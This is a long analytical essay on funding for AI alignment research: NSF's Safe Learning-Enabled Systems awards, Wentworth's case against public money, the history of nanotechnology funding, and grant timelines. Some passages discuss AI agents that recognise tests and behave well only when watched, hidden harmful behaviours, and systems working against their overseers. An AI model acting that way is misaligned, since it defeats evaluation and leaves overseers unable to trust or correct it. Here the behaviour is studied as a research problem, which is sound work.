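| Validation | Simulation, prototypes and trials on real systems, which may be small | A simulator, then a model car | 3,000 simulated tasks, then real programming work |

A researcher who studies deception could therefore have filled in every section, but the assumption in the Safety Plan would have been a problem. Suppose the agent sabotages none of the 3,000 simulated tasks. If it cannot tell tests from real use, the researcher can be about 95% confident that the true sabotage rate is below one in 1,000. If it recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well whenever it does, only 300 of the tests are informative, and the researcher can be equally confident only that the rate is below one in 100. If it recognises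 every test, the result sets no limit on the rate. The researcher would have to assume away the main problem or admit that the guarantee might not hold.

The researcher could get around this by deliberately training a model to hide a harmful behaviour and then checking whether some method of examining its internals finds it. That fits NSF's invitation to study internal logic and gives reviewers something to measure. However, to suit the call, the researcher would have switched to studying how to detect planted behaviour, even though nobody had forbidden the original question. It would still be unclear whether deception that arises by itself looks similar inside the model.

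A researcher studying the oversight of superhuman AI would have had more trouble with Components, because in 2023 no system was superhuman across the board. Chess and Go programs could stand in for one. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, says in *Grantmaking* that it gave Nicholas Tomlin of the University of California, Berkeley, a grant to explain the decisions of superhuman systems in such games. Tomlin's topic could probably have met NSF's requirements too, with some work on what "safe" means for a chess program.

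Agent foundations fits the programme's requirements worst, because a theorist in that subfield may have no learned component to describe and no system to test. NSF offered Foundation grants of up to $800,000 over three years and Synergy grants of up to $1.5 million over four. A Synergy proposal had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system, or NSF would return it unread. A Foundation proposal could rely more on simulation, but the theorist would still need something to simulate. A theorist who wrote "none yet" under Validation might have got the proposal past the format check, but reviewers would have marked it down.

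Schmidt Sciences, a private funder, made a different choice the following year. Its *SAFE AI Research Agenda* (2024) put formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, out of scope for the time being, stating that researchers could guarantee simple properties of AI systems but not yet complex safety properties. Another Schmidt Sciences programme asks for ways to oversee superhuman systems when people cannot directly judge whether an answer is correct or safe. NSF did not require proofs either, but it did require every applicant to name an end-to-end safety property and plan to demonstrate it. In the least mature parts of alignment, much of the research is working out what that property should be.

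### The projects NSF chose

NSF (2023) announced the first awards on October 31, 2023: 11 projects, for a total of $10.9 million. Based on the short summaries that NSF published, they divide up like this:

| System studied | Number | Lead institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, robots and other autonomous machines | 6 | Princeton; Pennsylvania; Pennsylvania with Berkeley; Illinois with South Carolina; Virginia; Nebraska with Augusta |
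| Power grids | 1 | Virginia Tech with Berkeley |
| Learning methods in general | 2 | Wisconsin; Michigan with Arizona State and Ohio State |
| Generative models | 2 | Harvard; UCLA with Illinois |

Some of these placements are judgement calls. The summary of the project shared by Pennsylvania and Berkeley mentions only learning-enabled systems in unknown environments. The project is in the top row because its Pennsylvania investigators, Nikolai Matni and George Pappas, belong to the university's robotics laboratory (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*).

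The Virginia project is typical of the largest group. It looks for rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software fails, then improves the software so that it does not fail in the same way again. The Princeton team is building a supervisor that watches a robot or car and steps in when necessary. The Wisconsin project, which is not designed for a particular machine, tries to detect when a model receives data unlike anything it trained on.

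Both projects on generative models have some connection with alignment. The Harvard project has "Near and Long Term" in its title and aims to provide mathematical assurance that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour. According to its summary, the UCLA and Illinois project will reduce unexpected failures, prevent bias and discrimination, align AI with human values and build public trust. These are nearly all the aims that people group under trustworthy AI, and it is hard to tell from the summary which of them the researchers would spend their time on.

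None of the 11 summaries mentions deception, overseeing systems more capable than people, or interpretability, although NSF had asked for interpretability directly. The summaries are only a few sentences long, so the projects may still include such work.

There is less information about the second round. The programme's investigators met in Philadelphia in February 2025, and the agenda in the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* lists 21 short talks by grantees. Nine of the talks match none of the first-round projects, and NSF had expected to make about nine awards per round, so these talks probably cover the second-round projects. CPS-VO, an online hub for research on computer-controlled physical systems, confirms two of those projects, both with start dates in October 2024.

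Four of the nine concern machines. Tianyi Zhang of Purdue University tests self-driving vehicles in near-collisions. Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of Georgia Tech and Andreas Malikopoulos of Cornell combine two kinds of learning for control. Momotaz Begum of the University of New Hampshire works on robots that help older people stay in their homes. *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems* (Lindemann, 2025) lists driving, warehouses, wildfire prevention and earthquake recovery as uses for the research.

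The other five are more varied, and two seem closely related to goal misspecification. Daniel Brown of the University of Utah spoke about learning safe rewards, the scores that define what a system aims for, when the researcher is uncertain about them. Sandhya Saisubramanian of Oregon State University spoke about refining a system's specification until its norms match people's. Another talk covered models that learn from networks of linked data, and another covered the long-term safety of people and AI systems that influence one another.

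The ninth is a project on large models. Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing for Safe Information Localization and Stitching*, starts from the fact that training a model for a new task changes its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If θ_pre stands for the original parameters and θ_i for the parameters after training on task i, the difference τ_i = θ_i − θ_pre is called a task vector. A researcher can combine several tasks by adding a weighted average of their task vectors to the original model:

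θ_m = θ_pre + Σ α_i τ_i, where the weights α_i are not negative and add up to 1.

Suppose one parameter is 0.50 in the original model, 0.70 after training on one task and 0.40 after training on another. The changes are +0.20 and −0.10, and averaging them gives the combined model a value of 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55. Zhao's team looks for sparse task vectors, in which most of the changes are zero. If a skill depends on only a few parameters, it should be easier to find and edit. NSF had invited this kind of work on a model's internal logic.

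Seven of the 11 first-round projects concern machines or power grids, compared with four of the nine that probably belong to the second round. With so few projects, the difference could easily be due to chance, and a talk's title may describe only part of a grant's work. Still, there is no sign that the programme narrowed.

The research that investigators presented was also mostly near-term. Hanlin Zhang of Harvard spoke about the impossibility of strong watermarking. A watermark is a hidden signal that identifies text or images as AI-generated, so this work matters a lot for detecting fakes but much less for controlling a highly capable system. The Nebraska and Augusta team presented a new specification language, which their abstract for *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* also describes. Engineers can use this type of language to write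 requirements about probability and time, such as that a car must have at least a 99.9% chance of stopping before the line within three seconds of a red light. One award that NSF lists under the partnership will validate its methods on small-scale autonomous vehicles and ends in July 2027. At least one first-round project, *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems*, continues until September 2027, so it is too early to judge the programme by its publications.

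### Why so many robots and vehicles?

The wording of the call influenced how applicants described their work. The CPS-VO abstract for *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, the project by Vamvoudakis and Malikopoulos, takes whole sentences from NSF's text with small changes. For example, a phrase about unprecedented conditions replaces NSF's "high-stakes" environments with "complex" ones. The rest proposes tools from control theory and formal methods. The investigators may have designed the project around the call, or they may have already had the project and borrowed the language. Larks worried about the second possibility, but the abstract alone doesn't show which happened.

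However, the call's wording cannot be the whole explanation. NSF used the same call for both rounds, so any real change in topics between them must have had another cause. The call also allowed proposals on interpretability and general-purpose models, but few of the winning projects covered these topics.

The supply of applicants probably matters more. Most of the programme's investigators came from control theory, cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical machinery) or formal methods, according to the Philadelphia meeting's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025). Researchers in these fields had been stating safety properties and testing them on machines for years. They could fill in NSF's four headings with material they already had, and American universities had many more of them in 2023 than academics who studied deceptive AI.

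The eligibility rules narrowed the supply further. NSF accepted proposals from American universities and American nonprofits such as independent research laboratories. Companies, individuals and foreign universities could not apply, which excluded many alignment researchers. An American alignment nonprofit could have applied, but all the first-round recipients were universities or university institutes. Applicants also had less than three months between the call and the first deadline. ChatGPT had appeared only in November 2022, so few academics would have had a research programme on chatbots ready by May 2023. They had more time before the second deadline, in January 2024, which might explain that round's wider range of topics.

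Researchers who did work on advanced AI could also get funding elsewhere. FAR.AI used a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy to fund people, but only those whom established experts had nominated. An academic with the right contacts could therefore get money from the same donor without writing an end-to-end safety plan for NSF. Larks had predicted that good safety researchers would prefer private money for reasons like this.

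The panels might also have been biased against work on generative models, for the reasons that apply to unfamiliar proposals generally, but the awards are weak evidence of this. If a third of the first-round proposals had been about generative models and the panels had picked 11 winners without regard to topic, they would still have chosen two or fewer on generative models about 23% of the time. If half of the proposals had been about generative models, that would have happened only about 3% of the time, and bias would be a more plausible explanation. A list of all the proposals by topic, with their scores, would largely settle the question. NSF keeps its reviews confidential, but Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, had access to the proposals, the reviews without names, and the panel summaries, so they could probably work out the answer.

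These explanations also overlap. According to *Science of Safe AI*, the safety of autonomous systems in control and robotics was the "catalyst" for the programme. If NSF had robots in mind from the start, that would have influenced the headings, which researchers noticed the call, and which experts NSF asked to review the proposals.

Larks was mostly right about who would get the grants, which went largely to academics in related fields. The suspicion that they would have to relabel their research seems less accurate, because a researcher who looks for fatal errors in self-driving software is already working on safety in the ordinary sense.

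There is also little evidence of drift in the strict sense of alignment researchers moving to near-term work because of the money. The public record suggests that NSF selected people who were already working on near-term safety. Testing for drift would require comparing what the same researchers studied before and after they came to depend on a call like this one. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems did not allow that comparison, because the alignment community had other funders and hardly relied on the programme. NSF also funds work in this area outside the programme. *Controlling Generative Models*, for example, is an NSF award of about $595,000 for work on chatbots and image generators.

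The programme's investigators knew their group was narrow, so Alur invited researchers in machine-learning theory and language processing to the Philadelphia meeting. One of the meeting's four discussion groups covered attacks on language models and AI agents, although the 2023 call had excluded adversaries. The resulting report recommends research on interpretability, AI agents and models that reason at length. If a later call included those ideas, NSF's agenda would move closer to alignment.

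### Does work on robots help with advanced AI?

Many of the people involved would not count a project on robots as a loss for alignment. Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fernández Fisac, who both attended the Philadelphia meeting, argue in *Human–AI Safety* (2024) that safety methods from control theory could carry over to generative AI. Control engineers have tools for analysing feedback loops, in which a machine's action changes what a person does and the person's response changes what the machine does next. AI researchers have detailed models of human behaviour but lack a mature way to analyse these loops. Bajcsy and Fisac want to combine the tools with the models so that a system can foresee a harmful interaction and avoid it.

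The Illinois and South Carolina project builds on a design called Simplex, in which a simple controller that engineers trust takes over when a more capable but less predictable one gets close to a dangerous state. Some alignment researchers propose a similar arrangement for advanced AI, in which a weaker, trusted model checks a stronger one's work. The Wisconsin research on unfamiliar data is also relevant because it could help detect the conditions in which goal misgeneralisation appears.

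The comparison fails in two ways. First, an engineer can define a collision and measure the distance to it, but nobody has an equally clear definition of a harmful plan inside a language model. *Science of Safe AI* acknowledges that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, and that monitors are limited because the correct answer is usually unknown while a system is running. Second, a car does not try to deceive its supervisor. Most of these methods assume that the system may be mistaken, whereas research on deception has to assume that it may be working against its overseers. A strict reader of the call might even have counted such a system as an adversary, and therefore out of scope.

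How much the projects are worth to alignment depends largely on which kind of failure matters more. If advanced AI systems mostly fail through error in unfamiliar conditions, much of this research should be useful, at least as a source of methods. If they fail by hiding their aims, most of it will probably help very little. Anyone who takes both possibilities seriously would want a mixed portfolio, but the first round heavily favoured research on error.

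Open Philanthropy seems to have accepted that tilt willingly. The call carries its name and logo alongside those of Good Ventures, and NSF described the programme as building on the three organisations' joint goals. Open Philanthropy made its grant under its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI, and described the purpose as finding ways to guarantee the safety of machine-learning systems. It may have thought that guarantees for today's systems were the best route to safety for later ones, or it may have accepted a narrower programme in return for NSF's $15 million and the attention of academics who had never considered AI safety. Either way, the first round's project summaries did not mention deception or superhuman systems, despite the donor's interest in advanced AI. The donors could only observe the review once the call was out.

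## How a surge of money can change what a field studies

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme was too small to change alignment research. It paid for about 20 projects, mostly by academics who already worked on near-term safety, and alignment's existing donors carried on as before. A much larger sum could change who works in the field, which results they admire and whom outsiders treat as its experts. John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, thinks government money would do so much harm in this way that the field would be better off with no money at all.

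### Why Wentworth would rather have no funding

Wentworth made this argument in July 2023, in an online discussion about whether alignment was short of money. Asked why so few people were lobbying governments to fund the research, Wentworth replied that the incentives attached to public funding would "spell doom for the field". Another participant doubted this and asked how a field with $100 billion a year could make less progress than a handful of hobbyists. Cancer research is very inefficient, this participant argued, but still achieves far more than 300 perfectly coordinated people could, even if no law or ethical rule held them back.

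Wentworth took up the comparison with cancer, imagining that cancer research starts out much like other medical research until a politician declares war on cancer and pours money into it. He pointed to a chart showing lower clinical trial pass rates for cancer than for other areas. He thought it plausible that cutting cancer funding tenfold would bring the pass rate back to normal and leave the actual benefits about the same. He added that the chart does not prove most cancer research useless, because research projects do not correspond one-to-one with trials.

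If a tenth of the money paid for a tenth of the trials, the pass rate would have to rise tenfold to produce as many treatments. In an invented example, 1,000 trials at a 4% pass rate produce 40 treatments, while 100 trials at 20% produce only 20. We would also expect a low pass rate if cancer is harder to treat than other diseases, or if companies sensibly test drugs that are less likely to work because a success is worth more. The comparison illustrates Wentworth's argument well but is weak evidence for it.

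He expects the harm to alignment to happen in stages. A government announces a very large sum, and researchers in nearby fields apply for it. Without lying, someone who makes image classifiers more reliable can write a new introduction about the dangers of advanced AI and carry on with the same experiments. Because alignment is a small field, newcomers soon make up more than 90% of it. They then decide which ideas spread, and later which proposals win grants, by standards that have little to do with solving alignment. The few people who understand the hard problems have to work them out alone and disguise their research to get it funded.

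Clinical trials partly protect medicine from this because they eventually show which treatments work, so cancer patients benefit from the good research even if there is also a lot of bad research. Alignment has no equally trustworthy test of progress, so Wentworth expects useful work to be harder to identify.

### Does the share matter, or the number?

Suppose 100 people do alignment research and 60 of them study the core problem, meaning whatever must be solved before very capable AI is safe. A government programme then attracts 900 more people, of whom 45 (5%) study the core problem.

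| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 100 | 1,000 |
| Researchers on the core problem | 60 | 105 |
| Their share of the field | 60% | 10.5% |
| Chance that they form a majority on a random panel of five | 69% | 1% |
| People a student must approach at random, on average, to find one | 1.7 | 9.4 |

The programme has nearly doubled the number of people studying the core problem, which is an improvement if progress depends on that number. But if progress depends on who reviews proposals, trains students and advises governments, the field has become much worse. People who accept every figure in the table can therefore still disagree about whether the money helped.

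Wentworth cares mainly about the share. When a critic asked him to name one kind of research that public funding would have prevented, he called it the wrong question and told a story about a farmer who catches a leprechaun. The leprechaun shows him the tree where the gold is buried, and the farmer ties a ribbon around the tree and goes home for a shovel. When he returns, every tree in the forest has a ribbon. Similarly, all 105 researchers could still be at work, but students, colleagues and officials would struggle to find them.

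Reading irrelevant papers and explaining oneself to puzzled reviewers takes time. But if the 45 newcomers are as good as the original 60, the field still does more work on the core problem unless each researcher's output falls by more than 43%. The newcomers may be less able or need years of training, in which case a smaller loss would cancel out the gain.

A low share of researchers on the core problem can also reduce their number later, when grants come up for renewal. Suppose the next round has money for only 800 of the 1,000 researchers. If those on the core problem win grants at the same rate as everyone else, 84 of them remain. If newcomers dominate the panels and researchers on the core problem win at half the rate of the others, about 44 remain, which is fewer than the 60 before the programme started. The number can fall below 60 only if the original researchers depend on the programme.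 If private donors kept paying them, at least 60 would remain whatever the panels decided.

The result also depends on the assumption that only 5% of newcomers choose the core problem. At 20%, the share of researchers working on it would still fall, to 24%, but their number would quadruple to 240. A funder can influence this figure through the call for proposals and the choice of reviewers, so a large programme need not be as blind as the one Wentworth imagined.

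### Who sets a field's standards

Wentworth calls the step from a low share to bad standards the median-researcher problem. An idea succeeds in a field when ordinary researchers cite it, teach it and build on it, so its success depends on what a researcher of about average ability can recognise as good work, even if the best people know better.

His main example is psychology, where many famous results turned out to be wrong when other researchers repeated the experiments. He thinks the best psychologists always understood enough statistics to recognise the bad studies, but the typical psychologist did not, so bad studies spread easily. He also points out that fields where fewer results replicate tend to attract students with lower average IQs. One critic called that weak evidence for his theory, since less able students could harm a field in other ways too.

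Other critics doubted that ignorance was the problem. One recalled a researcher who had admitted, before the crisis, that most work in the field had shaky foundations but saw no way to change how the field worked. As early as the late 1950s, someone had warned that psychologists were not publishing their negative results and that this could fill the literature with false claims. Practices hardly changed for decades. Wentworth could reply that the majority ignored an informed minority. But if researchers kept using bad methods because journals and universities rewarded those methods, better-trained researchers would probably have used them too.

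Influence is also very unequal, so a group with a low share of the field can still have a lot of influence, at least at first. The head of a laboratory decides how a dozen people work, and a few senior researchers train most of the students and publish most of the papers in leading journals. In the worked example, if a government chose reviewers only from the original 100 researchers, the chance of a panel with a majority who work on the core problem would stay at 69% after the 900 arrived. Strict conflict-of-interest rules might prevent this, and the original researchers would eventually retire.

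Wentworth's theory probably applies best to fields where nobody can see which work succeeded. In engineering, an average engineer can watch a better engineer's machine fly and copy the design. In psychology, the effects are small and noisy, but researchers can at least repeat an experiment and find that the result was wrong. One commenter argued that the fields to worry about are those that could never have a replication crisis. Agent foundations is close to being such a field, while interpretability makes testable claims and is closer to engineering.

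A participant in the 2023 discussion similarly argued that bad standards would be less of a problem in research with good feedback. Wentworth agreed that such research can provide a useful foundation. But he thinks the most dangerous problems are those with poor feedback, because people can usually fix a problem they can see coming. If everyone moved to topics where progress is easy to measure, the field would look healthy while neglecting the problems he considers most likely to kill us.

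### Does it matter that the money is public?

Much of this argument would apply to any large source of money, public or private. One critic replied that the problems came from the amount of money and the difficulty of the science, and that alignment was far from having too much money in 2023, when it was still a smaller field than linguistics. The figure of $100 billion a year is more than a thousand times the planned 2026 budget of the UK AI Security Institute. A programme that brings 20 people into a field of 100 affects the field very differently from one that brings in 900.

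Wentworth answered that the funder's understanding of the field is what matters. He argued that a politician at the top of a public programme almost never understands the research, and so either spends the money for political reasons or relies on whomever the field regards as experts. If average researchers choose those experts, relying on them only repeats the field's mistakes. Alignment's private donors, by contrast, had noticed the problem before it was fashionable, which suggests they understood at least part of it.

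This overlooks the officials and outside reviewers who choose which projects to fund. They may choose badly, but not because politicians don't understand the research. Universities have long used public money to support specialised work that no politician understands, as another participant pointed out.

Private grantmakers may also understand less than Wentworth supposes. The same participant had talked to several and concluded that most funding decisions in AI safety rest on superficial signs, because grantmakers seldom examine the technical details. The participant thought spreading money more evenly, as the training programme MATS had done with new researchers, would probably not be much worse than careful selection. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible because grantmakers are busy and have to judge work in a dozen specialities. If it is right, a private donor's advantage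 is mostly in choosing the field early, and that advantage shrinks once governments also decide that alignment matters.

About a year and a half after the exchange, Wentworth provided some evidence against his own emphasis on public money. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he argues that most alignment researchers already work on easy problems instead of the ones that decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. By his account, the field had already gone wrong while private donors still paid for much of it.

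The post explains this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice tries to get AI systems to reveal what they know. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge their answers. He gets small but visible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. This can happen even if nobody prefers easy problems, because funders can see Bob's output but cannot easily measure its effect on human survival. Wentworth thinks some newcomers also turn away from hard problems by instinct, then find reasons why an easier one is good enough.

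He blames recruitment more than funding. Many people entered alignment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and he thinks most of them lacked the technical ability to start on the hardest problems. He would recruit people at about the level of a physics PhD to form a largely separate community. That community would be small, but a high share of its members would work on the core problem.

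Readers who reviewed the post a year later disagreed. One found the streetlight description insightful but thought researchers could also do great work by following their curiosity. Another rated the post negatively, arguing that it got the technical background of MATS participants wrong and that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for solvable problems. This reviewer also thought that most work in many fields is poor, while a few people do good work. If alignment is like that, a low share of good work is normal, and the number of people doing it matters more.

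### Large public fields that still made progress

Wentworth's critics also named fields that had grown with public money and done well. One cited machine learning, which they believed was largely publicly funded. The field had become enormous and still made good progress. The critic suggested this was because researchers can quickly test whether a method works and because the leading conferences reject about three-quarters of submissions.

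Machine learning is a weaker reply to Wentworth because it has quick tests. A machine-learning researcher who claims a better method has to beat the previous score, so newcomers with poor judgement cannot easily promote a method that fails. Alignment's tests are much easier to game. A conference that rejects three papers in four helps only if its reviewers reject the right ones. Machine learning shows that size alone need not ruin a field, which supports more public money for interpretability but supports it much less for agent foundations.

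Another critic pointed to French mathematics. By their count, France had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, the most famous prize for young mathematicians, while the United States had won 15 with about five times the population. The critic credited France's many secure, publicly funded posts, and noted that Wentworth's own research looks more like academic mathematics than like cancer research. They thought that, without strong evidence to the contrary, we should assume that more money and more secure posts mean more people working on the problem.

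Someone else objected that mathematicians can check a proof line by line, whereas an alignment paper may contain correct mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems. This is a serious difference. Medals are also a rough measure, and France's schools and mathematical traditions may explain part of its success. But the example still challenges Wentworth's claim about public money in general, because a mathematician with a permanent job does not have to persuade a grant panel every three years, and so could continue their work even if the field's collective judgement were poor. Few recent public programmes for alignment offer similar security.

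### Would public money speed up AI capabilities?

Wentworth had a separate reason to oppose public funding, which he gave only when asked. He expected it to speed up AI capabilities more than it helped alignment. Leaving capabilities aside, he was unsure whether a large injection of money would do good or harm, and was confident only that any benefit would be at least ten times smaller than one would expect from the size of the budget. Including capabilities, he thought the effect would be clearly negative.

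The worked example fits Wentworth's more moderate claim. The field grew tenfold, so a naive estimate would be 900% more progress, but the number of people working on the core problem grew by only 75%, a twelfth as much. Because that is still a gain, the stronger conclusion that "no funding is better" also requires either a large loss of productivity or a large effect on capabilities.

He did not explain in detail how the effect on capabilities would occur, but some ways are obvious. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Researchers who arrive from machine learning may continue to improve performance because that is what they know how to do. They may also make systems seem safe enough to release while the deeper problems remain.

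Whether this outweighs the benefits depends on scale. AI companies spend far more on capabilities than any government spends on alignment, so a programme of tens of millions of dollars could do little to speed them up. A $100 billion programme might, especially if it trained thousands of engineers whom the companies then hired. Funders can also exclude some of this work, as NSF did in its 2023 call. Capabilities would advance just as quickly if a private donor paid the same people to do the same research.

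### What happened to nanotechnology

The best test of Wentworth's argument comes from nanotechnology, because no government has spent anything like $100 billion on alignment. Nanotechnology began as a bold idea with a few supporters, then received a surge of American government money.

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a talk about manipulating matter atom by atom. The engineer K. Eric Drexler turned the idea into a research programme. *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, traces the programme to a 1981 technical paper. Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", tiny mobile machines that would put atoms together precisely and so build almost anything the laws of nature allow. His technical book *Nanosystems* came out in 1992.

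The National Nanotechnology Initiative began in 2001 with an annual budget of almost half a billion dollars, which grew to nearly $1.5 billion by 2009. It covered the control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), where materials have unusual properties. As Open Philanthropy explains, this definition includes Drexler's kind of manufacturing, in which programmable machines would build large objects with atomic precision. It also includes carbon nanotubes, folded DNA and microscopes that can image single atoms, none of which would make such manufacturing possible. Many chemists and materials scientists already worked on these other topics, while hardly anyone worked on Drexler's machines.

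Relabelling followed quickly. Zyvex, which described itself as the first molecular nanotechnology company in the United States, complained that many firms were putting the word "nanotechnology" into their mission statements and product literature because it was fashionable. Zyvex had a commercial reason to object, but Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, made the same complaint about scientists. He argued that the broad definition let specialists from many fields attach Feynman's prestige to unrelated research. He wrote that they formed a coalition around the funding and obscured the original vision, because they misunderstood and distrusted that vision and feared that its dangers would alarm the public.

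In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that one laboratory accident with nanotechnology could destroy the world. He meant tiny machines that copy themselves without limit, which were part of Drexler's ideas in the 1980s but not of designs from 1992 onwards. In September 2001 Richard Smalley, a chemist and the initiative's leading scientific spokesman, argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. The Foresight Institute claims that Smalley wanted to protect government funding from Joy's warnings. It is at least as likely that Smalley believed what he wrote, even if the conclusion was also convenient for him.

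Congress had a chance to look into the question in 2003. According to The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, one version of that year's nanotechnology bill required a study of the technical merits of "molecular manufacturing", with a timeline and a research agenda if possible. Legislators changed the wording very late, and the final version required only a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them, as they do when a crystal forms. Chemists already knew that molecules do this, so studying it could not settle whether Drexler's machines would work.

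The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed the initiative in 2006. Foresight Institute reports that the review called for experiments towards molecular manufacturing. By the time of a later article in The New Atlantis, the government had spent billions of dollars on nanotechnology. The article found that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, or even to the basic experiments the council had recommended.

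### Why did Drexler's programme get no money?

In a 2003 public debate with Smalley, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler argued that the "dangerous illusion" that molecular manufacturing is infeasible had held back American progress. Together, this argument and his 2004 article give a version of Wentworth's story, in which newcomers outnumber the founders, but add that the newcomers had a reason to attack the founding idea. It frightened the public and might have put their own grants at risk.

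Luke Muehlhauser blames the advocates more. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), written for Open Philanthropy, he studied how several young fields grew, partly to learn how a donor should support research on the risks of advanced AI. He found that Drexler's supporters had written for a popular audience before they did much technical work. Chemists resented the attention, and some wrongly suspected that it had brought in a lot of money. The advocates also wrote dismissively about chemistry, although chemists were the people they most needed to recruit. Chemists responded by policing who counted as a real member of their field, which sociologists call boundary work. Muehlhauser saw the same pattern in cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope that future medicine can revive them.

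He was very uncertain whether any of this made a difference. He called his findings rough impressions, and most of his detailed examples of exclusion come from cryonics, as told by a cryonicist. He also accepted that both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful.

If Drexler's programme was technically unsound, the government was right to spend the money on chemistry and materials science instead. The Foresight Institute replies that nobody has found a flaw in the analysis and that prominent critics offered no support for their claims. But the institute advocates for the programme, and the lack of a published refutation is weak evidence that assemblers can be built. The 2006 review is better evidence, because the reviewers probably wouldn't have asked for experiments if they had thought the idea plainly impossible. Still, they may not have expected assemblers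 to work, since an experiment can be worth doing even when it is unlikely to succeed.

The timing also counts against the simplest version of Drexler's complaint, because his programme was not thriving before the initiative. People had been promoting it since the mid-1980s, about 15 years earlier, and it had never attracted much money. In the terms of the worked example, the share of nanotechnologists who worked on assemblers fell almost to zero, but their number was tiny before the surge and probably changed little. The programme might have grown, though, if even 1% of the federal money (about $5 million a year at the start) had gone to exploratory experiments.

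These explanations can all be partly true. Chemists may have had good technical doubts, disliked the advocates' tone, and seen a threat to their budgets, and each of these would have made it easier to ignore Drexler. The study that Congress dropped might have shown how strong the technical doubts were, and it would probably have cost very little compared with the rest of the programme. Its removal best supports Wentworth, because it deprived the field of a test of whether the newcomers were right. But a late change in wording is weak evidence of motive. Legislators may have wanted to avoid embarrassment, or they may have trusted chemists who told them there was nothing to study.

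### How alignment differs

Alignment is in a better position than Drexler's programme was in several ways, and in a worse one in at least one way:

- Alignment researchers can experiment on systems that exist. Drexler and Smalley argued about a machine that nobody could build, while someone who doubts a claim about deception in language models can test a language model. The most capable future systems are still out of reach, but their predecessors are not.
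- People from alignment organisations have influence over public programmes. Buck Shlegeris, for example, advises the Alignment Project, whereas the American nanotechnology initiative largely excluded Drexler.
- Alignment has much more private money. A few philanthropists kept molecular nanotechnology going, but only on a small scale. If a government defined alignment badly, many researchers could ignore it and live on private grants.
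- Alignment has no obvious finish line. If Drexler had built an assembler, everyone would have been able to see it work. No demonstration would prove as clearly that an AI system is aligned, so relabelled work is harder to expose in alignment than it was in nanotechnology.

Agent foundations has fewer of these advantages than the rest of alignment, and some of its supporters are as dismissive of mainstream AI research as Drexler's supporters were of chemistry. An organiser of a theory conference that Wentworth had praised criticised his 2024 post for this, warning that blanket dismissals would antagonise people and make it even harder to win support for theoretical work. Others replied that the harsh tone was necessary because the mainstream wins by default. They may be right that polite criticism changes little, but if a government funds agent foundations, machine-learning researchers will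 probably review many of the proposals.

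## Grant timetables and the speed of AI

Even if a government defines alignment well and picks good reviewers, getting the money to researchers often takes most of a year. The harm from this delay depends on which steps take the time and how quickly a research question loses its value.

### Where the time goes

Officials need time to write the call for proposals and agree it with any partners, and the agency may have to wait for its budget. Applications, review and contracting take more time. The winners then have to hire people and arrange access to computers and current AI models before the work can start.

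Official figures cover only the middle of this sequence. NSF measures the time from the deadline until a division director acts on the programme officer's recommendation. NSF's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report* gives an average of 5.87 months for the 2024 financial year and 6.49 months for 2025, against a target of six months.

At UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the median wait for a decision in 2025–26 was 194.5 days when researchers proposed their own topics and 127 days for targeted calls, according to Wonkhe's *UKRI’s new strategy*. The new targets are 90 and 60 days, and UKRI aims to halve its processing times by 2031. The rules for Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, generally allow five months after the deadline to tell applicants the result and eight months to sign the grant.

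These figures combine many fields, and alignment proposals may well take longer than average. The *Washington Update* from FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, reports that NSF struggles to recruit reviewers for small research communities and fast-moving technologies. Agent foundations has a small research community, and most other alignment research moves fast.

Review can be much quicker when applicants assess one another's proposals. A UKRI pilot of this approach cut the time from deadline to decision by 53 to 65%, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. The same cut would reduce the 194.5-day median to between 68 and 91 days, so the 90-day target looks achievable. However, applicants in a very small subfield would be judging close colleagues and direct rivals.

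Contracting is a small part of the delay in the United States. *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (Garisto, 2026) reports that the NSF office that finalises research grants took ten days on average in early 2026, excluding awards that NSF had put on hold at a few universities.

Hiring probably takes longer. NSF warns that anyone who commits to staff before a grants officer signs the agreement does so at their own risk, so a cautious university will not advertise a job until then. Most doctoral students start in the autumn, so a team that receives a grant in February may have to wait until October for a student.

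Access to computers and models varies by project. Anyone can pay to use a public model the same day, but a researcher who wants to study the internals of a leading model needs its developer's permission. Without it, the researcher may have to use a less capable open model.

### Two alignment programmes by date

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme and Britain's Alignment Project both funded work related to alignment, and both published their main dates.

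| | NSF programme | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Call opened | February 27, 2023 | July 30, 2025 |
| First deadline | May 26, 2023 | September 10, 2025 |
| Awards announced | October 31, 2023 | February 20, 2026 |
| Opening to deadline | 88 days | 42 days |
| Deadline to announcement | 158 days | 163 days |
| Opening to announcement | 246 days | 205 days |

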